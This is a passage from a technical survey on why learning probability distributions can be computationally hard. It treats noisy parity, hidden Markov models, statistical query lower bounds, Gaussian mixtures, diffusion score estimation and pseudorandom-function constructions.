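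The 1994 theorem is that, under the Noisy Parity Assumption, no efficient learner finds a good evaluator for every such machine. If one did, we could give it noisy parity examples, written as strings, and its evaluator would define a distribution $Q$. We could then predict the noiseless label of a new string $x$ by comparing $Q(x0)$ with $Q(x1)$, the probabilities of $x$ followed by 0 and by 1, and choosing the more probable label.

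The extended abstract leaves out the calculation that shows why this works, but it is short. Let $D$ be the machine's distribution. Since KL divergence adds up symbol by symbol, the total is at least the average divergence of the label given the first $n$ bits. Now take a string $x$ for which the prediction is wrong. The evaluator then gives the correct label a conditional probability $q$ of at most ½, while the machine gives it $1-\eta$. The divergence at this $x$ is

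$$(1-\eta)\log_2\frac{1-\eta}{q}+\eta\log_2\frac{\eta}{1-q}.$$

For $q\le\tfrac12$ this is smallest at $q=\tfrac12$, where it equals $1-H(\eta)$. If the predictions are wrong for a fraction $w$ of all strings, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(D\,\|\,Q)\ \ge\ w\,\bigl(1-H(\eta)\bigr).$$

So an evaluator with a divergence of at most $\varepsilon(1-H(\eta))$ mislabels at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of strings. At 10% noise, an evaluator with a divergence of 0.053 bits labels at least 90% of strings correctly.

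The learner can then use the predictions to recover the secret. To find out whether position 7 is in $S$, it takes a random $x$, flips the seventh bit and checks whether the prediction changes. Each of the two predictions is wrong at most 10% of the time, so the test gives the right answer at least 80% of the time, and a majority vote over a hundred random strings is almost certainly right. If the copying was efficient, the whole procedure is too, which contradicts the assumption.

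The argument also works with total variation distance. If the prediction for $x$ is wrong, then $Q$'s two probabilities for $x$ differ from $D$'s by a total of at least $2^{-n}(1-2\eta)$, so the fraction of wrong predictions is at most $2\,\mathrm{TV}(D,Q)/(1-2\eta)$. At 10% noise, a total variation distance of 0.04 again gives at least 90% correct predictions.

A next-token model is an evaluator, so the theorem applies to it. A good next-token copy of the machine would predict the label of any 100-bit prefix, and nobody knows how to find such a copy efficiently from samples when $n$ is large. But knowing the secret lowers log loss by only 0.531 bits per string, or about 0.005 bits per token, so a copy that flips fair coins would have nearly the best possible average log loss.

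### The same strings from a hidden Markov model

The machine's next state depends on the bit it emits, whereas a hidden Markov model moves first and then emits a symbol that depends only on its current state. The hidden state therefore has to contain the bit. In the version by Kakade and colleagues, a state is a triple $(z,b,t)$, where $t$ is the position, $z$ is the bit about to appear and $b$ is the parity of the secret bits before it. The model then picks the next bit at random and updates $b$ to $b\oplus z$ (addition modulo 2) if $t$ is in $S$. At the last position, $z$ equals $b$ except with probability $\eta$. This takes $4T$ states for strings of length $T$, or 404 for 100 input bits and a label.

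An algorithm that learns all hidden Markov models would therefore solve noisy parity. Mossel and Roch (2006) proved this in *Learning nonsingular phylogenies and hidden Markov models* while working on evolutionary trees. They also gave a polynomial-time algorithm for learning models whose transition matrices have determinants bounded away from 0.

The hard models are simple by one measure, called rank. Suppose we cut the strings after position $t$ and make a table with a row for each possible past, a column for each possible future, and the probability of that future given that past in each cell. For 100 bits cut in the middle, the table has $2^{50}$ rows, but only two distinct ones, because a past affects the future only through the parity of its secret bits. Learning theorists define the rank of the distribution as the largest rank of this table over all cuts, which is 2 here. Learning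 is hard because the learner must find out which rows are the same but almost never sees the same past twice. A learner that can choose its own prefixes can easily avoid this difficulty, as Kakade and colleagues point out.

### When the first three symbols are enough

A learner can model many hidden Markov models without inferring their hidden states. *A Spectral Algorithm for Learning Hidden Markov Models* (Hsu, Kakade and Zhang, 2008) showed that the frequencies of single symbols, pairs and triples at the start of the strings determine the probabilities of strings of any length, provided that every state has a positive probability at the start and the emission and transition tables both have rank $m$, where $m$ is the number of states. The condition on emissions requires at least as many symbols as states, and rules out a state whose output distribution is a mixture of other states' output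 distributions.

The earlier two-state example, in which $a$ mostly emits 0 and $b$ mostly emits 1, satisfies all three. Let $P$ be the table of pair frequencies, in which the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that the second symbol is $i$ and the first is $j$. Let $P_0$ be the same kind of table for the third and first symbols when the second is 0:

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0.376&0.174\\0.174&0.276\end{pmatrix},\qquad P_0=\begin{pmatrix}0.271&0.105\\0.105&0.069\end{pmatrix}.$$

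A learner can estimate both by counting. It then computes

$$B_0=P_0P^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}0.772&-0.108\\0.228&0.108\end{pmatrix},$$

and likewise $B_1$ from the triples with a 1 in the middle. These matrices update forecasts. At the start, the next symbol is 0 or 1 with probabilities $(0.55, 0.45)$. Multiplying this vector by $B_0$ gives $(0.376, 0.174)$, which are the probabilities of the strings 00 and 01. Multiplying by $B_0$ again gives $(0.271, 0.105)$, the probabilities of 000 and 001. The learner can go on like this for as long as it wants, and it never has to find out that there are states called $a$ and $b$.

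With more symbols than states, $P$ has no inverse, so the algorithm first uses a singular value decomposition to find the $m$ directions in which $P$ contains information. Inverting $P$ magnifies sampling errors when $P$ is close to losing rank, so the number of samples needed depends on the smallest singular values of the tables. Hsu and colleagues prove that the total error grows only polynomially with the length of the string. The earlier algorithm of Mossel and Roch relies on the same rank condition but recovers the transition and emission tables explicitly, which requires more data.

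This method fails to learn noisy parity. Unless the secret is tiny, the first three symbols are fair coin flips, so every entry of $P$ is ¼, the rank of $P$ is 1, and the algorithm returns a model with a single state that emits random bits. The true model has 404 states and only two symbols, so its emission table cannot have full rank.

Hsu and colleagues suggest handling mild failures of the condition by using blocks of several consecutive symbols in place of single ones, since two states that emit the same symbols now may differ in what they emit next. In noisy parity, however, the states $(z,0,t)$ and $(z,1,t)$ have the same distribution over every later symbol before the label, and the label helps distinguish them only in combination with every secret bit in between. For an early position, the blocks would have to span nearly the whole string, and the tables would have around $2^{100}$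 columns.

The same holds for any statistic that involves too few bits. If a group of bits omits even one secret position, the missing bit is equally likely to make the parity 0 or 1, so the label is independent of the rest of the group. When $S$ has 50 positions, all groups of up to 50 bits are exactly uniform. Among the groups of 51, only the one made up of the label and the 50 secret bits shows a signal, of 0.8. There are about $10^{29}$ ways to choose 50 positions out of 100, and a guess with 49 correct positions shows zero signal, just like a guess with none, so a method that improves its guess step by step can't tell whether it is getting closer. For learners that use only averages over the data, this leads to a lower bound that needs no unproved assumption.

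Hsu and colleagues thought that the hard hidden Markov models seem unlike those used in practice, and regarded the rank condition as a natural way to exclude them. Kakade and colleagues object that many interesting models violate the condition, including every model with fewer symbols than states. But a model can violate it and still produce a distribution that is easy to learn. Splitting state $b$ of the example into two identical states gives an emission table with three columns and rank 2, which violates the condition. The distribution over strings doesn't change, so the two-state method still learns it. Neither theorem applies to the many models that violate the condition but don't hide a parity.

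### Generators and recombined samples

The proof doesn't carry over to generators, because it needs the copy's probabilities for strings the learner chooses. A generator only produces a random string $x$ with a label attached, and the chance that it produces a particular 100-bit string is negligible. Running it yields more noisy examples, which the learner could already draw from the original. So Kearns and colleagues left open whether an efficient learner could find generators for these automata.

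Without noise, such a generator can be built by recombining stored samples, as the learner for Hidden Coin does. The generator stores a few more than $n$ examples and adds up a random selection of them, which gives a uniformly random string with the correct label. With noise, each example added makes the resulting label less likely to be correct.

Suppose the strings have 1,000 input bits, the noise rate is 10% and the copier has stored $2^{20}$ samples. There are at most $2^{20t}$ ways to pick $t$ of them, so sums of fewer than 50 samples can't cover all $2^{1000}$ possible inputs. A sum of 50 has a signal of at most $0.8^{50}$, about 0.00001, so its label is right at most 50.0007% of the time, compared with 90% for the original. Storing a trillion samples ($2^{40}$) would reduce the required number per sum to 25, but the signal would still be only 0.004 and the label right about 50.2% of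 the time. Shorter sums keep more of the signal, but then the copy can produce only a tiny fraction of the inputs, and its total variation distance from the original is close to 1.

The calculation shows only that adding up stored samples fails. It doesn't rule out a generator that works in some other way.

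## Lower bounds for learners that use only averages

One large family of learners uses the data only through averages, such as how often two bits agree or how steeply the average loss falls when a weight changes. A short proof shows, without any unproved assumption, that no learner in this family can copy noisy parity, whether the copy is a generator or an evaluator.

### Statistical queries

Kearns (1993), in *Efficient noise-tolerant learning from statistical queries*, defined this kind of learner. It submits a function $q$ with values between −1 and 1 and a tolerance $\tau$, and an oracle returns a number within $\tau$ of the true average of $q$ over the data. The learner never sees an individual example, and the oracle may return any number in that range, including the least helpful one. An efficient learner asks polynomially many of these statistical queries, uses functions that are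 easy to compute, and never needs a tolerance smaller than one over a polynomial.

Kearns wanted algorithms that still work when some labels are wrong. Randomly flipping labels at a noise rate $\eta$ multiplies the part of an average that depends on the labels by $1-2\eta$, so a learner that knows $\eta$ can divide that part by the same factor to correct it. The journal version, *Efficient noise-tolerant learning from statistical queries* (1998), shows that practically every class known to have an efficient learner, with the exception of parity, also has one that uses only statistical queries.

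Anyone with samples can answer the queries. An average over $1/\tau^2$ samples is typically within about $\tau$ of the true value, so a tolerance of 0.01 takes around 10,000 samples. The same samples can answer many queries fixed in advance, because the number of samples needed grows only logarithmically with the number of queries. A learner that has to ask exponentially many queries may therefore need very little data, but it needs exponential time.

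Feldman, Grigorescu and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical Algorithms and a Lower Bound for Detecting Planted Cliques*, extended the model from labelled examples to any problem about an unknown distribution, including copying one. They also defined a second oracle, whose errors are about as large as those of an average over $t$ samples. They list methods that fit the model, including k-means, principal component analysis, expectation maximisation (the usual way to fit hidden Markov models), Markov chain Monte Carlo and gradient descent.

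### Why averages reveal so little about a parity

Take the noisy parity strings again, with $n$ fair coin flips $x$ and a label $y$. Let $\pi_S(x)$ be 1 if $x$ has an even number of 1s in the secret positions $S$, and −1 if it has an odd number. For any query $q(x,y)$, let $g(x)$ be half the difference between $q(x,0)$ and $q(x,1)$. The average of $q$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}_S[q]=\mathbb{E}_U[q]+(1-2\eta)\,\mathbb{E}_x[g(x)\,\pi_S(x)],$$

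where $U$ is the distribution in which the label is a fair coin flip too. The secret affects the answer only through the last term, the correlation between $g$ and the secret parity.

Any two distinct parities are uncorrelated. The product $\pi_S(x)\pi_T(x)$ is itself the parity of the positions that belong to exactly one of the two sets, so it is 1 as often as it is −1. The $2^n$ parities therefore behave like perpendicular axes, and the squared correlations of $g$ with all of them add up as in Pythagoras's theorem:

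$$\sum_S\mathbb{E}_x[g(x)\,\pi_S(x)]^2=\mathbb{E}_x[g(x)^2]\le 1.$$

Suppose the oracle answers every query with $\mathbb{E}_U[q]$, the average for pure coin flips. This answer is within the tolerance unless the last term of the first equation exceeds $\tau$ in absolute value, which can happen for at most $(1-2\eta)^2/\tau^2$ subsets. With 10% noise and a tolerance of 0.001, each query rules out at most 640,000 subsets. There are about $1.3\times10^{30}$ subsets of 100 positions, so the learner needs about $2\times10^{24}$ queries to rule them all out.

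Before then, many secrets remain possible, and the learner has to output a good copy of the distribution with the true one. Any two of these distributions with different secrets are at total variation distance $(1-2\eta)/2$, or 0.4 at 10% noise. By the triangle inequality, no distribution can be less than 0.2 away from both. The learner's output, whatever its form, is therefore a good copy for at most one secret. The earlier proof used the copy to label new strings, so it needed an evaluator. This proof never uses the copy, so it also applies to generators and, for learners of this kind, resolves the question about them that Kearns and colleagues left open in 1994.

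The argument also works for functions that are only nearly uncorrelated. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020) defines the statistical query dimension of a class as the largest $d$ for which the class contains $d$ functions whose pairwise correlations are at most $1/d$. Blum, Furst and others proved in 1994 that a learner with tolerance $\tau$ needs at least $(d\tau^2-1)/2$ queries to learn a class of dimension $d$. Parities on $n$ bits have dimension $2^n$. Decision trees with $n$ nodes have dimension at least $n^{c\log n}$ for some constant $c$, because they can compute every parity of $\log n$ of the $n$ bits.

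The oracle in this proof picks the least helpful answer, whereas real sampling errors are random. In 2005, Yang replaced it with an oracle that draws fresh samples for each query and returns their exact average. According to Reyzin, a learner with this oracle still needs at least order $d$ samples in total. For 100-bit parities that is around $2^{100}$ samples, although a few hundred examples identify the secret.

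### Mixtures with a secret direction

The same kind of bound applies to Gaussian mixtures, which statisticians commonly fit to data. Each sample from a Gaussian mixture comes from one of $k$ bell-shaped clusters, chosen at random. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2016), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, found mixtures that are hard to learn even though their clusters barely overlap.

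In a small example with $k=3$, the data lie in $n$-dimensional space and $v$ is a secret direction. Along $v$, the data follow a distribution $A$, a mixture of three narrow Gaussians with standard deviation 0.1. Their centres are at −1.72, 0 and 1.72, and their probabilities are 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. In every direction perpendicular to $v$, the data follow a standard Gaussian. The clusters look like three parallel pancakes. Someone who knew $v$ could project the points onto it and see three groups separated by 17 standard deviations. But the points look almost perfectly Gaussian when projected onto a random direction.

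The centres and probabilities give $A$ the same first five moments (the averages of $x$, $x^2$ and so on) as a standard Gaussian. The second is 1, the fourth is 3 and the odd ones are 0. The sixth moment of $A$ is about 9.2, compared with 15 for the Gaussian. If the second moments had differed, a learner could have estimated the $n^2$ averages of products $x_ix_j$ and computed $v$ from them. Because the moments first differ at the sixth, it has to estimate averages of products of six coordinates, and there are about $n^6/720$ of those. With $k$ pancakes, a standard rule from numerical integration gives centres and probabilities that match the first $2k-1$ moments.

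Higher moments are an obvious thing to try, but the lower bound has to cover every other query too. Let $P_v$ be the distribution with secret direction $v$, and $G$ the standard Gaussian. The correlation between two candidates is

$$C(P_v,P_w)=\int\frac{P_v(x)P_w(x)}{G(x)}\,dx-1.$$

To compute it, Diakonikolas and colleagues write $A$ as a Gaussian multiplied by a sum of Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated under the Gaussian, just as parities are under coin flips. If $A$ matches the first $m$ moments, the coefficients $a_1,\dots,a_m$ are all zero. Turning the direction from $v$ to $w$ multiplies the term of degree $i$ by $(v\cdot w)^i$, where $v\cdot w$ is the cosine of the angle between them. So

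$$|C(P_v,P_w)|=\Big|\sum_{i>m}a_i^2\,(v\cdot w)^i\Big|\le|v\cdot w|^{m+1}\sum_{i>m}a_i^2.$$

For the three pancakes, $m=5$ and the sum of squared coefficients is about 3.9. In 10,000 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically around 0.01, so the correlation is at most about $4\times10^{-12}$.

The rest is a count, as with parities. Take a set of directions in which every pair has a correlation of at most $\gamma$, and let $\beta$ be the correlation of a candidate with itself. Suppose that for $N$ of these directions the true answer to a query is more than $\tau$ above the answer for the plain Gaussian. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives $N\tau\le\sqrt{N\beta+N^2\gamma}$, and therefore

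$$N\le\frac{\beta}{\tau^2-\gamma}$$

whenever $\tau^2>\gamma$. The same limit holds for answers that are too low, so each query rules out at most twice this number. High-dimensional space has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions. For any constant $c$ below ½, one can choose $2^{\Omega(n^c)}$ of them with all cosines at most of order $n^{c-1/2}$.

The resulting theorem concerns mixtures of $k$ Gaussians in $n$ dimensions, where $n$ is large compared with $k^8$. Even if every answer is as accurate as an average over roughly $n^{k/3}$ samples, a learner needs at least $2^{\Omega(n^{1/8})}$ queries to get within total variation distance ½ of the true mixture. With unlimited time, a learner could get within distance $\varepsilon$ of any such mixture using a number of samples polynomial in $n$, $k$ and $1/\varepsilon$. The algorithms known in 2017 took time $n^{g(k)}$ with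 $g(k)$ at least $k$, and the bound explains why decades of work on methods of this kind hadn't done much better.

The method gives a bound even for a single Gaussian if the data are contaminated. Suppose the source is within total variation distance $\varepsilon$ of a Gaussian with unknown mean. With enough time, a learner can recover the Gaussian to within a constant multiple of $\varepsilon$. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that a statistical query learner needs more than polynomial time to do this, though an efficient one can reach an error of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$.

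The proof for mixtures relies on the clusters being flat. For round clusters, *DDPM Score Matching and Distribution Learning* (Chewi, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer algorithm by Diakonikolas and Kane that learns a generator in time polynomial in the dimension, the number of clusters and $1/\varepsilon$, if the centres lie within a bounded region. Sorting the samples into their clusters is a separate task. *Low-degree polynomials lower bounds for clustering in small dimension* (2026) gives lower bounds on that task for methods that compute low-degree polynomials of the data, when the clusters are round Gaussians and far outnumber the dimensions. *PTF Testing Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (2025) extends the evidence that secret directions are hard to detect to tests that compare a low-degree polynomial with a threshold.

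### Small neural generators

Many generative models draw Gaussian noise and pass it through a neural network. *Learning (Very) Simple Generative Models Is Hard* (Chen, Li and Li, 2022) showed that a very small network can hide a direction. The network takes $d$ Gaussian numbers as input and has one hidden layer of ReLU units, which leave positive inputs unchanged and output 0 for negative ones. Each output coordinate uses only about $\log d/\log\log d$ of these units. Earlier lower bounds required networks with two hidden layers and polynomially many units.

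The network has to turn noise into a distribution whose low moments match a Gaussian's. A step function does this by sending the lowest sixth of the noise values to $-\sqrt3$, the highest sixth to $\sqrt3$ and the rest to 0. But a ReLU network can only approximate the jumps with very steep slopes, which require enormous weights. Chen and colleagues therefore start from a function with steep slopes and use a differential equation to flatten them gradually while keeping those moments fixed. The network then rotates its output so that the non-Gaussian coordinate points in the secret direction.

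Matching $m$ moments takes a number of units proportional to $m$ and weights as large as $m^{O(m)}$. These weights stay polynomial in $d$ only if $m$ is at most about $\log d/\log\log d$, which is why the network has that size. A statistical query learner then needs $d^{\Omega(\log d/\log\log d)}$ queries to produce a copy within a small constant total variation distance of the original, even with a tolerance as small as $d^{-\Omega(\log d/\log\log d)}$. This bound exceeds any polynomial in $d$ but is far smaller than the exponential bound for parities. As with parities, the bound applies to every kind of copy, including one that looks nothing like the original network.

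The problem becomes easy without a hidden layer. *Learning Distributions Generated by One-Layer ReLU Networks* (2019) studies outputs of the form $\mathrm{ReLU}(Wz+b)$, where $z$ is Gaussian noise, $W$ is a table of weights and $b$ is a list of offsets. Its algorithm recovers the parameters from samples, partly by estimating the angle between each pair of rows of $W$. When the offsets are zero, two outputs are both positive with probability $\tfrac12-\theta/2\pi$, where $\theta$ is the angle between their rows. A learner can therefore estimate the angle by counting how often both are positive, much as it found the shared coins in the circuits of OR gates.

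### The scores that diffusion models learn

Each time a diffusion model removes some noise, it uses the score, which is the gradient of the log density of the noised data. The score points in the direction where the density rises fastest. For a standard Gaussian the score at $x$ is $-x$, but for real data the model has to learn it from samples. In 2023 Sitan Chen, Sinho Chewi and others proved that, under mild conditions, accurate scores at every noise level are enough to generate samples from nearly the right distribution.

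Song (2024), in *Cryptographic Hardness of Score Estimation*, used that theorem to show that learning the scores can be hard. The argument uses evenly spaced pancakes in $d$ dimensions, at total variation distance more than ½ from a standard Gaussian. A tester who has accurate scores for an unknown source can compare them with $-x$, the score of a standard Gaussian. The two agree if the source is that Gaussian, but they can't agree at every noise level if the source is a stack of pancakes. Otherwise, denoising with $-x$ would generate the pancakes, when in fact it generates a Gaussian. Anyone who could learn scores with an average error of order $1/\sqrt{\log d}$ could therefore tell pancakes from a Gaussian.

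This result applies to all efficient learners, including those that look at individual samples, but it needs a cryptographic assumption. Song cites two proofs that telling pancakes from a Gaussian is hard. Bruna and others (2021) assumed that certain worst-case problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points, are hard. Gupte and others (2022) then showed that it is enough to assume the hardness of plain learning with errors, without the extra algebraic structure that the recent quantum algorithm needs. Exhaustive search over directions finds the hidden one from polynomially many samples, so the difficulty doesn't come from a shortage of data. It doesn't come from the size of the network either, because a standard residual network can represent the scores once someone knows the direction.

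Chewi and colleagues found a more general reason why scores can be hard to learn. Anyone who has the scores also has an approximate evaluator. To estimate the log density at a point, one adds random noise to the point at many levels, measures how well the scores predict the noise, and sums the losses. Up to known constants, the total approximates minus the log density. The estimated densities needn't add up to 1, but they are close to the true ones at most points. Scores are therefore hard to learn for any class that satisfies mild smoothness conditions and whose densities are hard to approximate. If learning with errors is hard, mixtures of at least $d^{c}$ Gaussians are one such class, for any constant $c>0$. The hardness result applies to learning scores with an error of about $1/\sqrt{d\log d}$, a stricter accuracy than in Song's result.

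*Denoising Is Stein* (2026) gives a lower bound for score estimation that needs no cryptographic assumption, but it applies only to learners that use statistical queries. The bound limits how large the tolerance $\tau$ can be, which suggests a sample count of about $d^{k^*/2}$. Here $k^*$ corresponds to $m+1$ above, the degree of the first moment that differs from the Gaussian's. For the three pancakes that would be $d^3$. The step from tolerance to samples is heuristic, because the bound allows queries with very large values, and estimating the average of such a query may take more than $1/\tau^2$ samples. The paper also does not prove a matching lower bound for gradient descent on the denoising loss.

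Whether generators for Gaussian mixtures are hard to learn by unrestricted methods remains an open problem, and Chewi and colleagues list it as one. Their proof, like Song's, needs scores or densities to tell two sources apart, and a generator provides only more samples. Risteski and Vuong (2026), in *A computational phase transition for learning-to-sample from Ising models*, proved that generators are hard to learn for certain Ising models, which are networks of interacting two-valued variables. The theorem of Diakonikolas and colleagues covers generators for Gaussian mixtures, but only for learners restricted to averages.

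### Algorithms that look at individual samples

In 2012 Feldman and colleagues knew of only one algorithm, Gaussian elimination, that provably had no statistical query version. It recovers a noiseless parity by solving linear equations. The bound for parities holds at every noise rate, including zero, where elimination needs little more than $n$ examples. Elimination works by adding particular examples together so that the unwanted positions cancel. This exact arithmetic can't be done with a single average that has a tolerance of 0.001.

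Even with noisy data, a learner that sees individual examples can efficiently learn some classes that statistical queries can't. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* gave the first efficient noise-tolerant algorithm for such a class, the parities on the first $O(\log n\log\log n)$ bits. The algorithm uses block merging, which also works on individual examples.

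*Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (2021) finds some secret directions with a different method, LLL, which is a standard algorithm for finding short vectors in a lattice. Suppose the pancakes are infinitely thin and evenly spaced, so that the projection of every sample onto $v$ is an unknown whole number times a fixed spacing. Any $d+1$ samples in $d$ dimensions satisfy a linear relation, which the learner can compute. Projection onto $v$ preserves this relation, so the unknown whole numbers satisfy it too. LLL finds small whole numbers that fit, and solving linear equations then gives $v$. This takes polynomial time and only $d+1$ samples. *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction* (2021) also applies LLL to problems of this type.

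The method needs the samples to many decimal places, because some whole numbers will always roughly fit a linear relation. If the pancakes are substantially thick, the relation between the true whole numbers no longer holds closely enough for LLL to pick them out. The pancakes in the hard mixtures of Diakonikolas and colleagues are that thick, so LLL doesn't solve them.

A statistical query bound rules out many standard methods without any assumption, but these examples show that a problem with exact algebraic structure may still have a fast solution. For thick pancakes and for noisy parity with a fixed noise rate, the evidence against a fast solution comes from cryptography.

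### When gradient descent is a statistical query learner

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. At each step, the training program computes how the loss on each example in a batch would change with each weight, averages over the batch, and adjusts the weights accordingly. Each entry of the gradient is one of these averages, so it looks like the answer to a statistical query.

For noisy parity, these averages contain almost no information about the secret. If each example contributes between −1 and 1 to a gradient entry, the sum of squares above shows that the typical difference over all secrets between the true average and its value for pure coin flips is at most $(1-2\eta)\,2^{-n/2}$. For 100 bits and 10% noise, this is $7\times10^{-16}$, while the sampling error for a batch of a million examples is around 0.001. A student network trained on such strings therefore gets almost the same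 gradients as one trained on coin flips.

Whether gradient descent can do more than a statistical query learner depends on the batch size and the precision of the arithmetic. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) worked out this dependence for predicting labels in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*. Let $b$ be the number of examples in a batch, and suppose the computer rounds each gradient entry to a multiple of $\rho$.

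If $b\rho^2$ is larger than a constant times the logarithm of the number of weights and steps, a statistical query learner can simulate the whole training run. This is because the sampling error in such a large batch is smaller than the rounding error, so the rounded gradient is a valid answer about the whole distribution. Under this condition, all the lower bounds for predicting labels also apply to gradient descent.

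If $b\rho$ is below 1/8, gradient descent can simulate any algorithm that learns from samples, including Gaussian elimination. The gradient is then precise enough to reveal exactly how many examples in the batch have a given property, and the learner can use such counts to extract a single example. It first counts the strings in the batch that start with 1 and chooses a first bit at random in proportion to the counts. It then takes a fresh batch and does the same for the second bit, counting only strings that start with the chosen first bit. It continues until only one string in the batch matches the bits chosen so far, then reads off the rest of that string.

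With 10 bits of precision, $\rho$ is about 0.001. This simulation then works for batches of fewer than 128 examples, while the theorem that confines gradient descent to statistical queries applies only to batches of well over a million. Neither theorem determines what gradient descent can do with batches between these sizes.

The simulation also needs a network whose starting weights and connections are designed to make the gradients return the required counts. The theorem doesn't show that an ordinary network would find such a procedure by training on samples. Even the specially designed network can only run a known algorithm, and nobody knows an efficient one for noisy parity.

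## Distributions that no efficient learner can generate

The noisy parity proof covers every efficient learner but rules out only evaluators. The statistical query bounds also rule out generators, but only for learners that work from averages. Kearns and colleagues' 1994 paper, which contains the noisy parity proof, also shows that if one-way functions exist, no efficient learner of any kind can find generators for all the distributions that small circuits produce. This class of distributions is much richer than the one in the noisy parity proof, because the circuits must be able to perform cryptography.

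### Pairs from a pseudorandom function

The proof uses pseudorandom functions, which cryptographers can build from any one-way function. For each length $n$ there are $2^n$ functions $f_k$, one for each key $k$, and each maps $n$ bits to $n$ bits. Anyone with the key can compute $f_k$ quickly, but its values look random to anyone without the key.

The following test makes this precise. A tester may request the values of $f_k$ at polynomially many strings of its choice. It then chooses a new string $x$, receives $f_k(x)$ and $n$ random bits in random order, and must identify which is $f_k(x)$. If $f$ is pseudorandom and the key $k$ is random, no efficient tester succeeds with probability more than negligibly above $1/2$.

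Let $D_k$ be the distribution that picks a random $x$ and outputs $x$ followed by $f_k(x)$. Someone with the key can easily generate such pairs or compute their probabilities. Suppose that an efficient learner could find a good generator for every $D_k$ from samples. A tester could then use it to pass the exam:

1. It picks random strings, requests their values and gives the resulting pairs to the learner. They are exactly samples from $D_k$.
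2. It runs the learned generator once and gets a pair $(x,y)$.
3. If $x$ is new, it names $x$ as the exam string. If $y$ is one of the two strings it receives, it answers $y$. In all other cases it guesses.

This works if the generator produces correct pairs with new $x$ often enough. Let $Q$ be the generator's distribution, and suppose its KL divergence from $D_k$ is at most $\ell$ bits. Since $D_k$ gives each correct pair probability $2^{-n}$,

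$$\mathrm{KL}(D_k\,\|\,Q)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_x\log_2\frac{1}{Q(x,f_k(x))}-n\le\ell.$$

So the logarithm is at most $n+\ell$ on average. Say that $Q$ covers $x$ if it gives the correct pair a probability of at least $2^{-(n+\ell+2)}$. If $Q$ covered fewer than a fraction $1/n$ of all strings, the average would be more than

$$\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)(n+\ell+2)=n+\ell+1-\frac{\ell+2}{n},$$

which exceeds $n+\ell$ once $n>\ell+2$. Therefore $Q$ covers at least $2^n/n$ strings, and their correct pairs have a total probability of at least $1/(4n2^\ell)$. The tester has requested the values of only polynomially many strings, a vanishing share of these. A single run of the generator thus produces a new correct pair with probability at least $1/(5n2^\ell)$.

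For $n=100$ and $\ell=1$ this is one in a thousand, whereas a random guess at $f_k(x)$ is right once in $2^{100}$ tries. The tester then passes about 50.05% of its exams. Its advantage over guessing is small but shrinks only polynomially as $n$ grows, which contradicts the assumption that $f$ is pseudorandom.

The argument holds even for very bad copies. With $\ell=2\log_2 n$, the probability of a new correct pair is still $1/(5n^3)$. A generator that outputs $2n$ random bits has a divergence of exactly $n$ bits, so a learner can trivially reach $n$ bits but can't efficiently reach any fixed multiple of $\log n$.

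The 1994 paper only sketches this proof. Sweke, Seifert and colleagues (2020) wrote it out in full and extended it to total variation distance in *On the Quantum versus Classical Learnability of Discrete Distributions*. A direct count shows that the argument tolerates large errors in this distance. The original distribution produces a correct pair with a new $x$ almost every time, so a generator at distance $\varepsilon$ does so with probability at least about $1-\varepsilon$. Even at a distance of 0.99, at least about one output in a hundred would be a new correct pair, and the tester would win.

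The same argument fails for noisy parity because the tester needs the function's true value at whatever $x$ the generator picks, and noisy parity examples come only at random strings. Sweke and colleagues asked whether functions that look random only to testers with random examples would be enough for the proof, and offered conjectures but no answer.

### From hard classification to hard generation

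The theorem may hold under a weaker assumption than the existence of one-way functions. Xiao's *Learning to create is as hard as learning to appreciate* (2010) assumes instead that classification is hard. In classification, a learner sees examples that an unknown small circuit has labelled yes or no, and has to label new ones. This is hard if one-way functions exist, but nobody knows whether the converse holds. Xiao proved that if classification is hard for examples that small circuits can generate, then learning generators for small circuits is hard too.

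The proof assumes an efficient learner of generators and uses it to build a classifier. It combines each example and its label into one string and gives these strings to the learner, which returns a circuit $C$ that turns random bits into labelled examples. $C$ generates its own examples, but a classifier has to label a given example $x$. Doing this with $C$ requires random bits on which $C$ outputs $x$ together with some label.

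Finding those bits means running $C$ backwards, which would be infeasible if $C$ were one-way. By the 1994 theorem, however, an efficient learner of generators would break every pseudorandom function, which implies that no circuit is one-way. An efficient algorithm can therefore sample nearly uniformly from the random bits that work. The classifier feeds the sampled bits into $C$ and reads off the label. If the labels are noisy, it repeats this several times and takes the majority.

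This argument applies the learner to the labelled examples and also, inside the inversion algorithm, to pseudorandom functions that may be far more complex. The theorem therefore concerns the class of all small circuits, and it can fail for a particular class. Xiao gives an example that, like Hidden Coin, uses squares modulo a product $N$ of two secret primes. The examples are numbers labelled by whether they are squares, mixed with others that reveal the digits of $N$. Labelling a given number is hard under the quadratic residue assumption. Producing labelled numbers is easy for anyone who knows $N$: pick a random $r$ and output either $r^2$, labelled "square", or $-r^2$, labelled "not a square". The second label is always right if both primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. (Some non-squares don't have this form, but a quick test recognises them.)

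### A class that a quantum computer can learn from one sample

The 1994 proof can use pseudorandom functions from many sources, and the choice of functions determines which computers the hardness result applies to. Sweke and colleagues chose functions that are secure against ordinary computers but not quantum ones.

Let $p=2q+1$ be a prime, where $q$ is also prime, and let $g$ be a number whose powers run through all the squares modulo $p$. The decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption is that someone who sees $g$, $g^a$ and $g^b$, for random secret exponents $a$ and $b$, can't efficiently tell $g^{ab}$ from $g^c$ with an unrelated random $c$. So $g^b$ and $g^{ab}$ look like two independent random squares, although both come from the single secret $b$.

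The function $f$ starts from a secret key $b$ and reads the input $x$ bit by bit. For each 0 it replaces the current number $b$ with $g^b$, and for each 1 with $(g^a)^b$. After each step it converts the result back into an exponent by replacing any result $y$ above $q$ with $p-y$. The output is the number left after the last bit. Each sample in the class consists of $x$, $f(x)$ and the public values $p$, $g$ and $g^a$.

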